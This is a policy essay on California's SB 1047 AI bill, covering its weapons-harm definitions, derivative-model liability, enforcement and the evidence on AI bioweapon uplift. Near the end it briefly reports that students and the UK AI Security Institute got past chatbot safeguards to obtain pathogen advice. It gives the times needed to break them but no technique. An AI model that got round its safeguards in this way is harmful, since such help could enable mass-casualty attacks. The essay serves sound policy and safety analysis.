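These changes addressed some of the criticism. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (August 2024) quoted an objection that developers would need a way to shut down "all derivative models", even after other people had downloaded them. The bill had stopped requiring this two months before the article appeared.

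But neither change removed the original developer's responsibility for small amounts of fine-tuning, at least on the reading the drafters probably intended, and judging by staff's own figures, small amounts can matter. Wiener's point about existing lawsuits was also incomplete, because those lawsuits come after an injury, whereas SB 1047 would have required the developer, before releasing a model, to consider what changes strangers might make to it, and sometimes to keep it private.

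The engine comparison leaves out foreseeability, which weakens it. Courts often excuse a manufacturer when someone alters its product in a way nobody could have expected. Developers expect people to remove the safeguards from open models and can try removing them before release, so it is fairer to ask them to plan for this than to ask an engine maker to anticipate every car its engine might go into.

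The remaining difficulty is that an open release is permanent. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't block a dangerous use it discovers later, as it could if it sold access through a website, so it has to get the decision right the first time. This puts a heavier burden on open models, but it is also a reason to take more care before releasing them.

The Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, argued in June that exempting derivatives (modified models) would encourage people to build on the largest companies' models instead of training new ones.

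### The two exclusions for other people's contributions

The enrolled text has two exclusions that bear on this dispute. One, dating from 3 July, applies when someone combines a covered model with other software, such as another AI model. It excludes the resulting harm if the covered model added nothing material to the other software's ability to bring it about.

The purpose is clearly to protect developers whose models played only an incidental role. For example, if a program for designing viruses used a covered model to write its help pages, the model's developer should not be held responsible for the viruses.

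The wording works badly when the covered model is the dangerous part. If a model gave a terrorist a complete attack plan through an ordinary voice app, the model and the app would be combined software, but the model would not have made the app itself any more dangerous. Read literally, the exclusion would apply to this case and to almost every model, since people nearly always reach a model through other software. A court would surely have rejected that reading. The wording in SB 53, Wiener's 2025 bill, solves this problem. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that bill's exclusion applies if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm".

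The August amendments added an exclusion for harms "not caused or materially enabled by the developer's creation, storage, use, or release" of a model or derivative. This seems redundant, because the bill already covered only harms caused or materially enabled by a model, and every model has a developer who created it.

The exclusion makes more sense for modified copies. A copy that a stranger has altered is still a derivative, so harm done by the copy could count even if everything dangerous about it came from the stranger. The exclusion shifts the focus back to what the original developer contributed. The state could have replied by citing the word "creation", since the copy would not exist if the developer had not created the original. But Calvin's example of the attacker who could have started from scratch shows that the sponsors did not want that connection to be enough.

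### An open model, a stranger and a biology tool

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a covered model. A stranger spends $50,000 fine-tuning a copy, which removes its refusals and teaches it some virology. The stranger then connects the copy to a separate, small biology model that predicts how mutations change a virus. Terrorists use the two models to make a virus that kills hundreds of people.

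The virus is a biological weapon that has caused mass casualties, so the remaining question is whether it can be linked to the company's model. The fine-tuning cost too little to make the stranger a developer under the bill. On a literal reading, it also cost too little to make the copy a derivative, but connecting the biology tool makes the copy a derivative anyway.

The answer then depends on what the copy did. The table assumes that the information was not public and, except in the last row, that no model outside the bill's coverage could have given the same help.

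| What the altered copy did | 7 February | 20 June | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the biology tool for terrorists who could not have used it themselves | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Rewrote the tool's results as a neater report | Does not count | Arguably counts | Does not count |
| Solved problems in the laboratory that had nothing to do with the tool | Counts | Counts | Probably counts |
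| Gave help that a small model with the same extra training could have given | Does not count | Counts | Probably does not count |

In the February column, "counts" means the company's model had a hazardous capability, because experts could have made the same modifications to it and shown the same danger.

When the copy runs the tool, it contributes directly to what the tool can do, so the other-software exclusion does not help the company. The exclusion was written for the case of the neater report. In the laboratory case, the company could have made the literal argument that its model did nothing for the biology tool, but the model's help was real, and a court would probably have found a way to count it.

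The last case is the closest to Calvin's example. The dangerous knowledge came from the stranger's virology data, and a small model would have worked as well, so the company could have argued that its release made no material difference. That argument would have been much harder to make if the cheap fine-tuning worked only because the original model was already so capable.

The 20 June text reaches furthest in this scenario because it had neither the old added-difficulty test nor the later word "materially".

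Even if the harm counted, the state would also have had to show that the company had broken one of its duties. The state would probably have looked at the tests the company ran before release. The bill's definition of modifications included adding tools and other software, so a careful company would have tested its model after fine-tuning it and connecting it to the best biology tools available. It could not have tested the model with tools that did not yet exist, and after publishing the weights it could not have withdrawn them when a better tool appeared.

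## How sure a developer had to be, and when the state could sue

The effect of the weapons clause depended on how hard developers had to work to prevent the harm it named. Few large models would have passed if developers had to rule out any chance that a model could help make a nerve agent. A requirement to be reasonably careful would have been much easier to meet.

The bill's wording changed from "reasonably exclude the possibility" to "reasonable assurance" and then to "reasonable care". This was less of a step-by-step weakening than it appears, because the February bill already used "reasonable assurance" for safety protocols, and every version used another standard, "unreasonable risk", to decide whether a developer could release a model.

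| Print (2024) | To escape most of the bill | In the safety protocol | To release a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | Reasonable assurance that the model has no such capability or that safeguards will prevent critical harm | No unreasonable risk |
| 5 June | Reasonable assurance that the model has no hazardous capability | Same | Same |
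| 20 June | No way to escape | Reasonable assurance that the model poses no unreasonable risk | Same |
| Enrolled text | No way to escape | Reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk | Same |

### The positive safety determination

The California Legislature's February text required a developer to decide, before training a model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to reasonably rule out that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, even after allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications.

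A developer that made this finding did not need a safety protocol, a shutdown capability or an annual certification. But it had to certify the finding under penalty of perjury, and an unreasonable finding gave it no protection. A finding was unreasonable if the developer overlooked a foreseeable risk, and a risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model had identified it by the time of release. So if one company's tests showed that its model could help grow a dangerous virus, competitors that later released comparable models could not easily claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

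CalChamber complained in April that the certainty this required was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". The complaint had some merit, because a test can show that a model helps with a weapon, but a test that finds no such help may only mean that the testers asked the wrong questions. The perjury threat was less serious than it sounded, because perjury requires a person to state something they know or believe to be false. By March the bill also excused good-faith errors if the developer reported them within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied.

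### Judging a model before training it

The Chamber's other objection was the "catch-22" of having to judge a model before training it.

Senate Judiciary Committee staff wrote in April that the bill required a developer to "determine whether it can make" the finding, and that a developer that answered "no" could still train the model. Staff expected most developers to answer "no".

The reply was correct, and the objection became even weaker later that month, when the optional "limited duty exemption" replaced the finding. By 5 June the developer also needed only "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability. The bill defined this term only as not meaning "full certainty or practical certainty".

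The Chamber nevertheless repeated the argument in June, in almost the same words and with more success. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the Chamber had explained why developers were in "an impossible position". They did not mention the Senate staff's reply.

The committee abolished the exemption, which is unlikely to have been what the Chamber wanted. Until June, a company that spent $200 million training a model only on weather records could have avoided most of the bill by showing that the model could not help anyone make a weapon. After the change, it would have needed a protocol, tests and audits like everyone else, although its weapons tests would presumably have been short.

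The committee made two other changes to the duties. Under the February bill, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and staff worried that this only required them to try. The committee changed the wording so that a developer "shall not" release one. But it also deleted a similar duty to refrain from *training* such a model, so a developer that expected its next model to be dangerous could train it, as long as it took precautions.

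### From assurance to care

The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly, that nobody can foresee every harm, and that reasonable care is the most common standard in tort law.

Reasonable care describes a developer's conduct, so a developer can take it without having reasonable assurance that its model is safe. Suppose a company runs every test that experts recommend, and the results on biological weapons are still unclear. It has probably taken reasonable care in its testing, but it may not have reasonable assurance, because the tests did not show whether the model is safe.

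This made the protocol easier to write, but it did not make a dangerous model legal to release. In the California Legislature's enrolled text, the ban on release depends on whether "there is an unreasonable risk" and does not mention care. A developer that had done everything it reasonably could still had to withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

The bill did not define "unreasonable", so a court would probably have weighed the likelihood and size of the harm against the cost of avoiding it. American judges sometimes use a formula for this, in which a precaution is required if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. For an attack that would kill 1,000 people, *L* is $13 billion at the US Department of Transportation's value of about $13 million per life. If releasing a model without a certain safeguard adds a one-in-a-thousand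 chance of that attack, *P* × *L* is $13 million, so under the formula the safeguard is required if it removes the added risk and costs less than that.

Nobody could have measured *P* that precisely for a new model. But the calculation shows why the weapons clause kept much of its force under a softer standard, since even a small probability of mass casualties can be an unreasonable risk.

The enrolled text listed four things for courts to consider when judging a developer's care:

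- the quality of its safety protocol
- how faithfully it followed the protocol
- whether the protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers of comparably powerful models
- how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks of critical harm

The third factor could have helped a company that was no worse than careless competitors. But the bill described the factors as "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could still have decided that the whole industry was testing too little for weapons risks.

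### What Anthropic asked for

The listed factors match a request from Anthropic. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it would support SB 1047 only if the Legislature changed it substantially. Among other changes, Anthropic asked that the quality of a company's protocol be a factor in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

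But the idea predated the letter. The February bill required the planned Frontier Model Division to draft jury instructions for lawsuits over hazardous capabilities, using very similar factors. One was whether the developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to others, and the enrolled text has the same three words. Anthropic may well have prompted the factors' move into the main text, but much of the wording was already in Wiener's February bill.

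Anthropic objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", under which the state could seek large penalties before anyone was hurt. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, and that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily require the wrong things. Anthropic's own safety policy had taken months to write, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities.

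Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Companies would have to publish a protocol but could decide what went into it. If a catastrophe followed and a defect in the protocol had materially contributed, the company would share liability, even if someone else had carried out the attack. Anthropic argued that an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help a terrorist, whereas a laptop maker can't realistically prevent one from using its product to plan an attack.

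Anthropic thought this approach would also appeal to people who doubted that AI posed catastrophic risks, since they could ignore those risks "at their own peril". But a weapon of mass destruction would mostly harm people other than the developer who ignored the risk. The developer might also be unable to pay damages for thousands of deaths, so the threat of a lawsuit would be a weaker deterrent.

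| Anthropic's request in July | Result in the enrolled text |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only the duty to have, publish and follow a protocol, honesty about it, and the prevention of imminent catastrophe | Partly granted: penalties for unsafe conduct need harm or an imminent risk, but injunctions do not |
| Count the quality of the protocol in judging reasonable care | Granted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted, but another agency received some of its powers |
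| Remove mentions of perjury | Granted |
| Remove the rule on uniform prices for models and computing | Granted |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents, not 72 hours | Refused |
| Delete the catch-all from the list of critical harms | Refused |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from critical harm | Refused, with a limited exception for federal contracts |

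Anthropic's request about military operations would have narrowed the weapons clause. As written, the clause covered a nuclear strike by the United States if a covered model had materially enabled it, and Anthropic did not want developers to be liable for force the government had authorised. The enrolled text suspended a developer's safety duties only where they would "strictly conflict" with the terms of a federal contract.

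The Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file on 7 August, according to FastDemocracy. The suspense file holds expensive bills until the committee decides on them together. SB 1047 came out amended eight days later.

In a 21 August letter from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to Governor Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the new version as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It believed the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was "not certain of this". It predicted that serious misuse of AI would be possible in perhaps one to three years, and gave biology and cyberattacks as its main examples.

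In the letter, Anthropic did not go so far as to ask Newsom to sign the bill. It was still worried about injunctions and audits. Although the state's guidance on protocols would not be binding, its rules for auditors would be, and auditors had to check whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic feared that the state could use the audits to impose detailed requirements indirectly, though it did not expect this.

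### A smaller agency and a larger board

The Frontier Model Division would have had considerable influence over how the weapons clause was applied. The February text required developers without a positive safety determination to "implement all covered guidance", which included the Division's guidance and industry best practices. The Division would also have advised the Attorney General on possible violations.

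When the Legislature abolished the Division in August, the Government Operations Agency took over three of its tasks: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Developers only had to "consider" the guidance. If the agency had recommended a particular test of whether a model could help users with pathogens, a developer could have used a different one but might later have had to persuade a court that the choice was reasonable.

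The Board of Frontier Models, which the privacy committee had added in June to supervise the Division, stayed in the bill and grew from five members to nine. In June, three seats were for the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and each house appointed one more member. None of the seats required knowledge of weapons. The enrolled text gave the governor five appointments, subject to Senate confirmation, and one had to go to an expert in "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapons". Others were for experts in AI safety and in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

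Because of the "or", one kind of expertise was enough, so a nuclear physicist could have filled the seat without knowing how to judge a model's advice on viruses. The agency's regulations needed the board's approval, and the expert would have had one of the board's nine votes. The expert would have had no power to approve or block a particular model.

### The enforcement section

Only the Attorney General could sue under section 22606 of the enrolled text. It allowed a civil action for any violation of the bill's main chapter, but the available remedies depended on the violation:

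- **Penalties for unsafe conduct.** These applied if a violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or if it was "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. The violation had to occur in 2026 or later.
- **Penalties for other people and duties.** Retaliation against whistleblowers carried penalties from the Labor Code. Cluster operators and auditors faced up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million for a related series.
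- **Court orders.** The state could ask for an injunction, which orders a company to do or stop doing something, or a declaration that the company had broken the law.
- **Money for harm.** The state could seek damages, including punitive damages where existing law allowed them, and its legal fees.
- **Anything else** that the court thought appropriate.

The section also voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers, and let courts disregard corporate structures that companies had unreasonably set up to avoid liability.

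For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the first penalty could not exceed $10 million. The February version based the limit on all development costs except labour, which would usually have been higher. The harm needed for a penalty was much smaller than a critical harm. If a developer carelessly released a model that could help with biological weapons, and someone used it to make a toxin that injured one person, the state could have sought a penalty. But it would have had to prove that the developer had breached a duty, and most of those duties concerned the risk of mass casualties or similar catastrophes.

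The biggest change was to the conditions for penalties and injunctions. In the February version, the state could seek a penalty for any violation, but a court could grant an injunction or order the deletion of a model only in response to "harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The August text applied that condition to penalties instead and set none for injunctions.

Calvin pointed out that California law already reserves injunctions for conduct that threatens irreparable injury, so they would still be hard to get. They may have been a little easier for the Attorney General to get. In a 1983 case about a county ordinance that provided for injunctions, the California Supreme Court held that when a government shows it will probably win, courts presume that the public's interest outweighs the defendant's, though the defendant can rebut that presumption.

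### A worrying test and no attack

Suppose a developer tests a finished covered model before release and finds that it could guide a novice through growing and spreading a deadly virus. Its help would be substantial, the information it gives is not public, and nobody has tried to make the weapon.

| | 7 February | 20 June | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer train a larger successor? | Not if an unreasonable risk remains | Yes, with precautions | Yes, with precautions |
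| Can it release the model? | Not if an unreasonable risk remains | Not if there is an unreasonable risk that it "can" enable the attack | Not if there is an unreasonable risk that it "will" materially enable the attack |
| Can the state seek a penalty for a violation? | Yes | Yes | Only if the violation is an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Can the state get an injunction? | Only for an imminent risk or threat | Same | Yes, under the usual rules for injunctions |

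The test result is not a violation under any of these texts. Under the February text, it would have prevented a positive safety determination, so the developer would have had to follow its protocol, add reasonable safeguards and hold the model back if they were not good enough. If the developer released the model anyway, that text required the Attorney General to sue on reasonable cause, using the word "shall". According to the committees' later summaries, the Attorney General could sue but did not have to.

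The June text required the developer, before release, to assess whether the model was capable of "causing" a critical harm and to prevent it from "causing" one, but neither duty mentioned enabling. Read literally, the duties did not cover a model that only advised a terrorist. The protocol and the ban on release did cover enabling, so the developer could not safely have ignored that risk. The enrolled text added "materially enabling" to both duties.

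Under the enrolled text, the developer would have had to record the tests, take reasonable care over safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. The enrolled text also extended the June version's ban on commercial and public use to every use except training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. A company could not, for example, have let its own scientists use the model for drug research if that posed an unreasonable risk of a biological attack.

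If the developer broke the ban, the state could have asked for an injunction at once, but getting a penalty would have been harder. The developer could have argued that the risk was not imminent, because growing a virus takes months and nobody was known to be trying. The state could have replied that any user could start that day, or that "imminent" describes only "risk", so any "threat to public safety" would be enough. The second reply is weaker, because it would make the condition easy to meet in almost every weapons case.

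The state might also have learned of the danger too late. The developer's first statement to the Attorney General, with the results of its assessment, could have come up to 30 days after release. If the developer had published the model's weights, an injunction at that point could not have recovered the copies. Before receiving the statement, the state would have depended on the published protocol, an audit or a worried employee. The June version would have required an accredited auditor's certificate before release, but only from 2028. The enrolled text would have started audits in 2026 and made them annual, so a release would not have had to wait for one.

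### Still too strict, or already too weak

The August amendments did not satisfy most opponents. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas on 19 August that the changes had added flexibility and clarity, but that there were "still substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Three days later the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, saying its requirements were premature and duplicated federal work. OpenAI also wanted federal regulation and thought the bill would create legal uncertainty, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

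The complaint that the bill duplicated federal rules was weak where weapons were concerned. President Biden's executive order required developers to report on their tests and security, but no federal law required them to withhold a model because it might help someone make a biological weapon. The complaint about uncertainty was stronger. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had warned in April that "reasonable" appeared in so many definitions and standards that the bill might be hard to interpret, and the August amendments used it in more places.

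Much of the criticism came before the final text, and so did some of the support. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, dated 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They were defending the stricter July version, which still let the state seek penalties before any harm, so the August version arguably fell below their minimum.

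A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* found Anthropic's preference for deterrence "particularly concerning". The worry is easy to understand for biological weapons, since a lawsuit after an epidemic can't bring anyone back, and Anthropic itself thought serious misuse might be only a year away. But the Legislature adopted only part of the proposal, keeping the compulsory tests, the ban on risky releases and the power to go to court before an attack. The critics' best remaining point was that a company that broke the ban but happened to cause neither harm nor an imminent threat would have paid no civil penalty for the release.

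## Whether weapons were the right harm to name

Better drafting could have answered most objections to SB 1047's definition of harm, but not those of critics who thought AI models would never help anyone kill large numbers of people, or that nobody had shown they could. If those critics were right, developers would have paid for tests and held back useful models to prevent something that was not going to happen, however carefully the Legislature defined "weapon" or "enabled".

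### The speculative-harm objection

The bluntest objection came early, in Chamber of Progress' *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024), a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee dated 11 March. Todd O'Boyle wrote for the trade association that the bill made developers "engage in speculative fiction about imagined threats". He mentioned "machines run amok" and other nightmares that he said had "no basis in reality".

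The examples in his letter were all of machines escaping human control. He did not mention CBRN weapons, although they came first on the bill's list of harms. Someone who wants to kill people could use a model's help in a weapons attack without the model escaping human control, so the letter did little to weaken the case for the weapons clause.

O'Boyle had a better point about fine-tuning. He said the February rule on capabilities that only outside experts could bring out forced developers into "ever-more-fantastical games of 'what if'". A developer can hire experts to test what they can bring out, rather than guess, but it can't test every modification that a stranger might think of.

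He also thought the law should deal with "problematic users" and applications instead of the companies that build models. Fortune (2024) reported in July that other critics objected to the bill's focus on models over their uses, and quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng as saying that there were sensible proposals for AI regulation but SB 1047 was not one. Regulating uses is reasonable for most harms, but it works less well for weapons. Making a nerve agent to kill people is already a serious crime, and someone prepared to commit mass murder is unlikely to obey another rule about how to use a chatbot.

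Representative Zoe Lofgren made a more careful case. Lofgren, whose district includes part of San Jose, was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published her letter of 7 August to Senator Wiener, in which she argued that:

- There was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models had led to mass casualties or the creation of weapons.
- AI was already causing other harms, such as discrimination, misinformation and sexual deepfakes, which the bill largely ignored.
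- Nobody had yet developed standard tests that would let a developer confirm that a model could cause a critical harm.
- The bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, which small firms and researchers relied on.

Lofgren said that the evidence did not justify the bill's burdens, though she did not say that the danger was imaginary. She asked the Legislature to put the bill aside for more study.

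For the first claim, Lofgren cited *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. It concluded that existing research was not good enough to measure how much risk open models added beyond that of older technology. This supports her complaint about missing evidence, but it gives no reason to think the risk was small. She also cited a July 2024 federal report, which advised the government to monitor open models for emerging risks but not to restrict them for the time being.

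Lofgren repeated the objection after the August amendments, in a 19 August letter to the Assembly speaker written with Representative Anna Eshoo. They argued that the way to prevent CBRN attacks was through federal rules on the "physical tools" needed to make the weapons. They also argued that the bill would have "minimal effect" on attackers because Californians could download a dangerous model released in another state.

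This argument is harder to answer because it holds even if models are dangerous. An attacker needs materials and equipment as well as instructions, and controls on materials and equipment stop attackers wherever they got their instructions. The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, because the material for a bomb is so hard to get.

The argument is weaker for biological weapons, where much of the equipment has ordinary uses and American companies that sold synthetic DNA mostly screened their orders voluntarily in 2024. Controls on materials can also work alongside duties for AI developers. A company doing business in California could not have avoided the bill by releasing a model from Texas, though California might have struggled to enforce the bill against a company that did no business in the state.

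In a letter of 23 August, published by the technology trade association CCIA (2024), a coalition of trade groups objected that a third party could fine-tune a model on CBRN data that the original developer had never used. This is a serious point about who should be responsible, but it fits poorly with the claim that the threat was fictional, since it assumes that a model with the right data could be dangerous.

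### What supporters answered

The staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) replied to the Chamber of Progress in April that its dismissal of the threat stood "in direct contrast" to what industry leaders and leading academics had said in public. They pointed to a one-sentence statement from 2023 that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it.

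Staff also quoted two of the best-known AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton said the risks were "very real" and that the law needed "real teeth" to address them. Bengio said that AI systems beyond a certain level of capability could threaten public safety and that developers should test them properly.

These statements show that novelists were not the only people worried about AI, but they are weak evidence about weapons. Neither man mentioned CBRN weapons in the passages staff quoted, and the 2023 statement referred to pandemics and nuclear war only as comparisons. Expert opinion is also a poor substitute for an experiment when one is possible.

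More usefully, the committee also noted in its analysis that seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models before release for risks in areas such as biosecurity. According to CalMatters, those three later opposed SB 1047. They could still argue that a state law was the wrong way to require the tests, but they could hardly call the risks imaginary.

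Supporters did not claim that the models of early 2024 were dangerous enough to meet the bill's definition. Wiener told the committee that these models did "not yet possess hazardous capabilities" but showed warning signs. On their campaign website, the sponsors called the hazardous capabilities "extreme capabilities that models currently do not possess" and thought that models trained in the next couple of years might have them.

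The two sides agreed more than their letters suggest. Lofgren said there was little evidence of harm from existing models, and the sponsors said existing models lacked the dangerous capabilities. They disagreed about whether to legislate before evidence of harm appeared. The bill covered only models larger than any in use, so tests of existing models could not have resolved this disagreement.

In their letter of 7 August, Bengio and colleagues answered the "science fiction" charge by arguing that if the risks were really fictional, companies "should have no issue with being held accountable for mitigating them". This is a good answer to worries about lawsuits, because nobody can sue over an attack that never happens, but a weaker one to worries about cost, because a company has to pay for tests and audits even if its model is harmless. Estimates given at the June hearing suggest that testing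 would have added a few per cent at most to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train. The loss when a nervous company decides not to release an open model is much harder to estimate.

They also argued that society should be prepared in case the risks turned out to be real. The Senate staff quoted Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who thought that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm. The argument is strong for biological weapons, since the first clear proof might be an epidemic. But taken alone it would justify rules against any imaginable disaster, so supporters also needed some reason to think that this one was likely.

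Wiener tried to give one in his reply to Lofgren. In a letter of 11 August, Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, separated the bill from "Terminator" scenarios and said it addressed tangible dangers such as new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid. For weapons he relied on these points:

- An expert who had tested one model intensively said such tools had improved within a year from "absolute crap" to "quite good".
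- Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expected advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens soon.
- OpenAI and Anthropic had both named CBRN capabilities as a potential threat from their own models.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology advised developers to test for them.

The first two are informed opinions about a trend, and the others show that companies and government took the danger seriously. None of them measures how much a model would help an attacker.

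Wiener had a fuller answer to the charge that he was neglecting present harms. He listed nine other bills then before the Legislature, on subjects such as deepfakes, election material and automated decisions, and explained that California usually addresses such problems in separate bills.

In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to the House Democrats, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, went further than Wiener. Gandhi wrote that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical" and that AI systems had already given "practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons". Whether that was fair depends on what counts as practical assistance, and by August 2024 several groups of researchers had tried to find out whether AI systems provided any.

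### The evidence in 2024

The study closest to Gandhi's claim was a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later summarised for legislators. Students spent an hour asking several chatbots whether people without special training could cause a pandemic. They got round the safeguards, and the chatbots named four possible pathogens and gave advice on obtaining and spreading them.

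The exercise showed that the safeguards of the time were weak, but not that the chatbots made an attack easier, because no comparison group tried the same task with a search engine and nobody tested the advice in a laboratory. The researchers recommended both independent testing of models before release and stricter screening of DNA orders, which combines Wiener's approach with Lofgren's.

Two better-designed studies appeared in January 2024. In one, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND, a research institute, had small teams role-play planning a biological attack over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Experts then scored how workable the plans were. The difference between the two groups' scores was not statistically significant.

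OpenAI ran a larger trial with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Each participant answered questions about the stages of making a biological threat, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, the average score was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

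These trials were the best evidence available for Lofgren's position, but she did not cite them, and Wiener did not mention them in his reply. Neither result would have shown a hazardous capability under the bill's original test, which was whether an attack would be "significantly more difficult" without the model.

But both trials had important limits. They used models from 2023 and measured planning on paper. A lack of statistical significance also does not prove there was no effect. RAND's main comparison had only about a dozen teams, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The psychologist Gary Marcus criticised OpenAI for correcting its results for the number of comparisons it had made, a standard precaution that also makes a real effect easier to miss.

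The evidence on chemical weapons came from a different kind of AI. In 2022 a team led by Fabio Urbina changed a program for designing drugs so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. According to the Assembly committee's staff, it produced 40,000 candidates within six hours, and the researchers predicted that some would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. They did not make any of the molecules, which would have been a separate and difficult problem. The result was a good reason to worry about AI and chemical weapons. But the program was tiny compared with the models SB 1047 covered, so the result gave little support for limiting the bill to models that cost $100 million.

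More evidence came while the bill was awaiting Governor Newsom's decision. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and rated its CBRN risk "medium", up from the "low" it had given GPT-4o a month earlier. OpenAI concluded that o1-preview could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but would not enable novices to make one, because doing so takes practical laboratory skill.

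### What later tests found

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025), which issued a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June. The report was built around the principle of "trust but verify". *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) says the group found that evidence of CBRN risk had grown between the two versions, with developers reporting "capability jumps".

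Two of those developers had become more worried. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In July it began treating a new product, ChatGPT agent, as if it had reached that level, and added safeguards. It called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the product could give novices that help.

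Anthropic had taken a similar step in May with Claude Opus 4. In a small trial, people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic released the model with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous, though it had not concluded that it definitely was.

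Companies choose their own tests and thresholds, so outside results are a useful check. In April 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about problems in laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44% correctly, while expert virologists answered about 22%, even though they received questions matched to their specialities.

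The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure, compared with using the internet alone. It had also found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, though this was getting harder. Its testers needed about ten minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later.

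These results all concern written work. The most direct test of practical skill was more reassuring. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models or the internet alone. They spent up to eight weeks attempting harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

In results published in February 2026, 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty ranged from a moderate disadvantage to more than a doubling.

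In the same month, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues reported a very different result for work done at a computer. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biology problems relevant to weapons risk as novices with the internet alone. On most of the tests for which the researchers had experts' scores, the novices with AI outscored the experts.

The two trials are compatible, because a model can explain a procedure well to someone who still can't carry it out. Few people in either group at Active Site finished all the tasks, so the trial could not detect a small change in the chance of doing so. It also used models from mid-2025, and both the models and people's skill in using them have improved since. Still, its result is a reason not to treat a high score on a written test as proof that a novice could make a weapon.

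The public evidence is mostly about biological weapons. Chemical weapons have received less study, and governments keep much of their work on nuclear risks secret. The weapons clause treated its four kinds of weapon alike, but the case for including biological weapons was much easier to check than the case for nuclear or radiological ones.

Later events have weakened O'Boyle's claim that the threats had "no basis in reality". Lofgren's narrower claim was fair for the models of August 2024. The sponsors' guess that this might change within a couple of years was also good, since within a year two leading companies could no longer rule out that their models would give novices serious help.

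### Newsom's veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 after hearing from supporters and critics. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported that he did so at the urging of critics including Google, the open-source organisation Mozilla and eight House Democrats from California. He gave his reasons in a message of about three pages.

Most of the criticism concerned how the bill chose which models to regulate. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. The industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had made the same complaint to the Senate in April.

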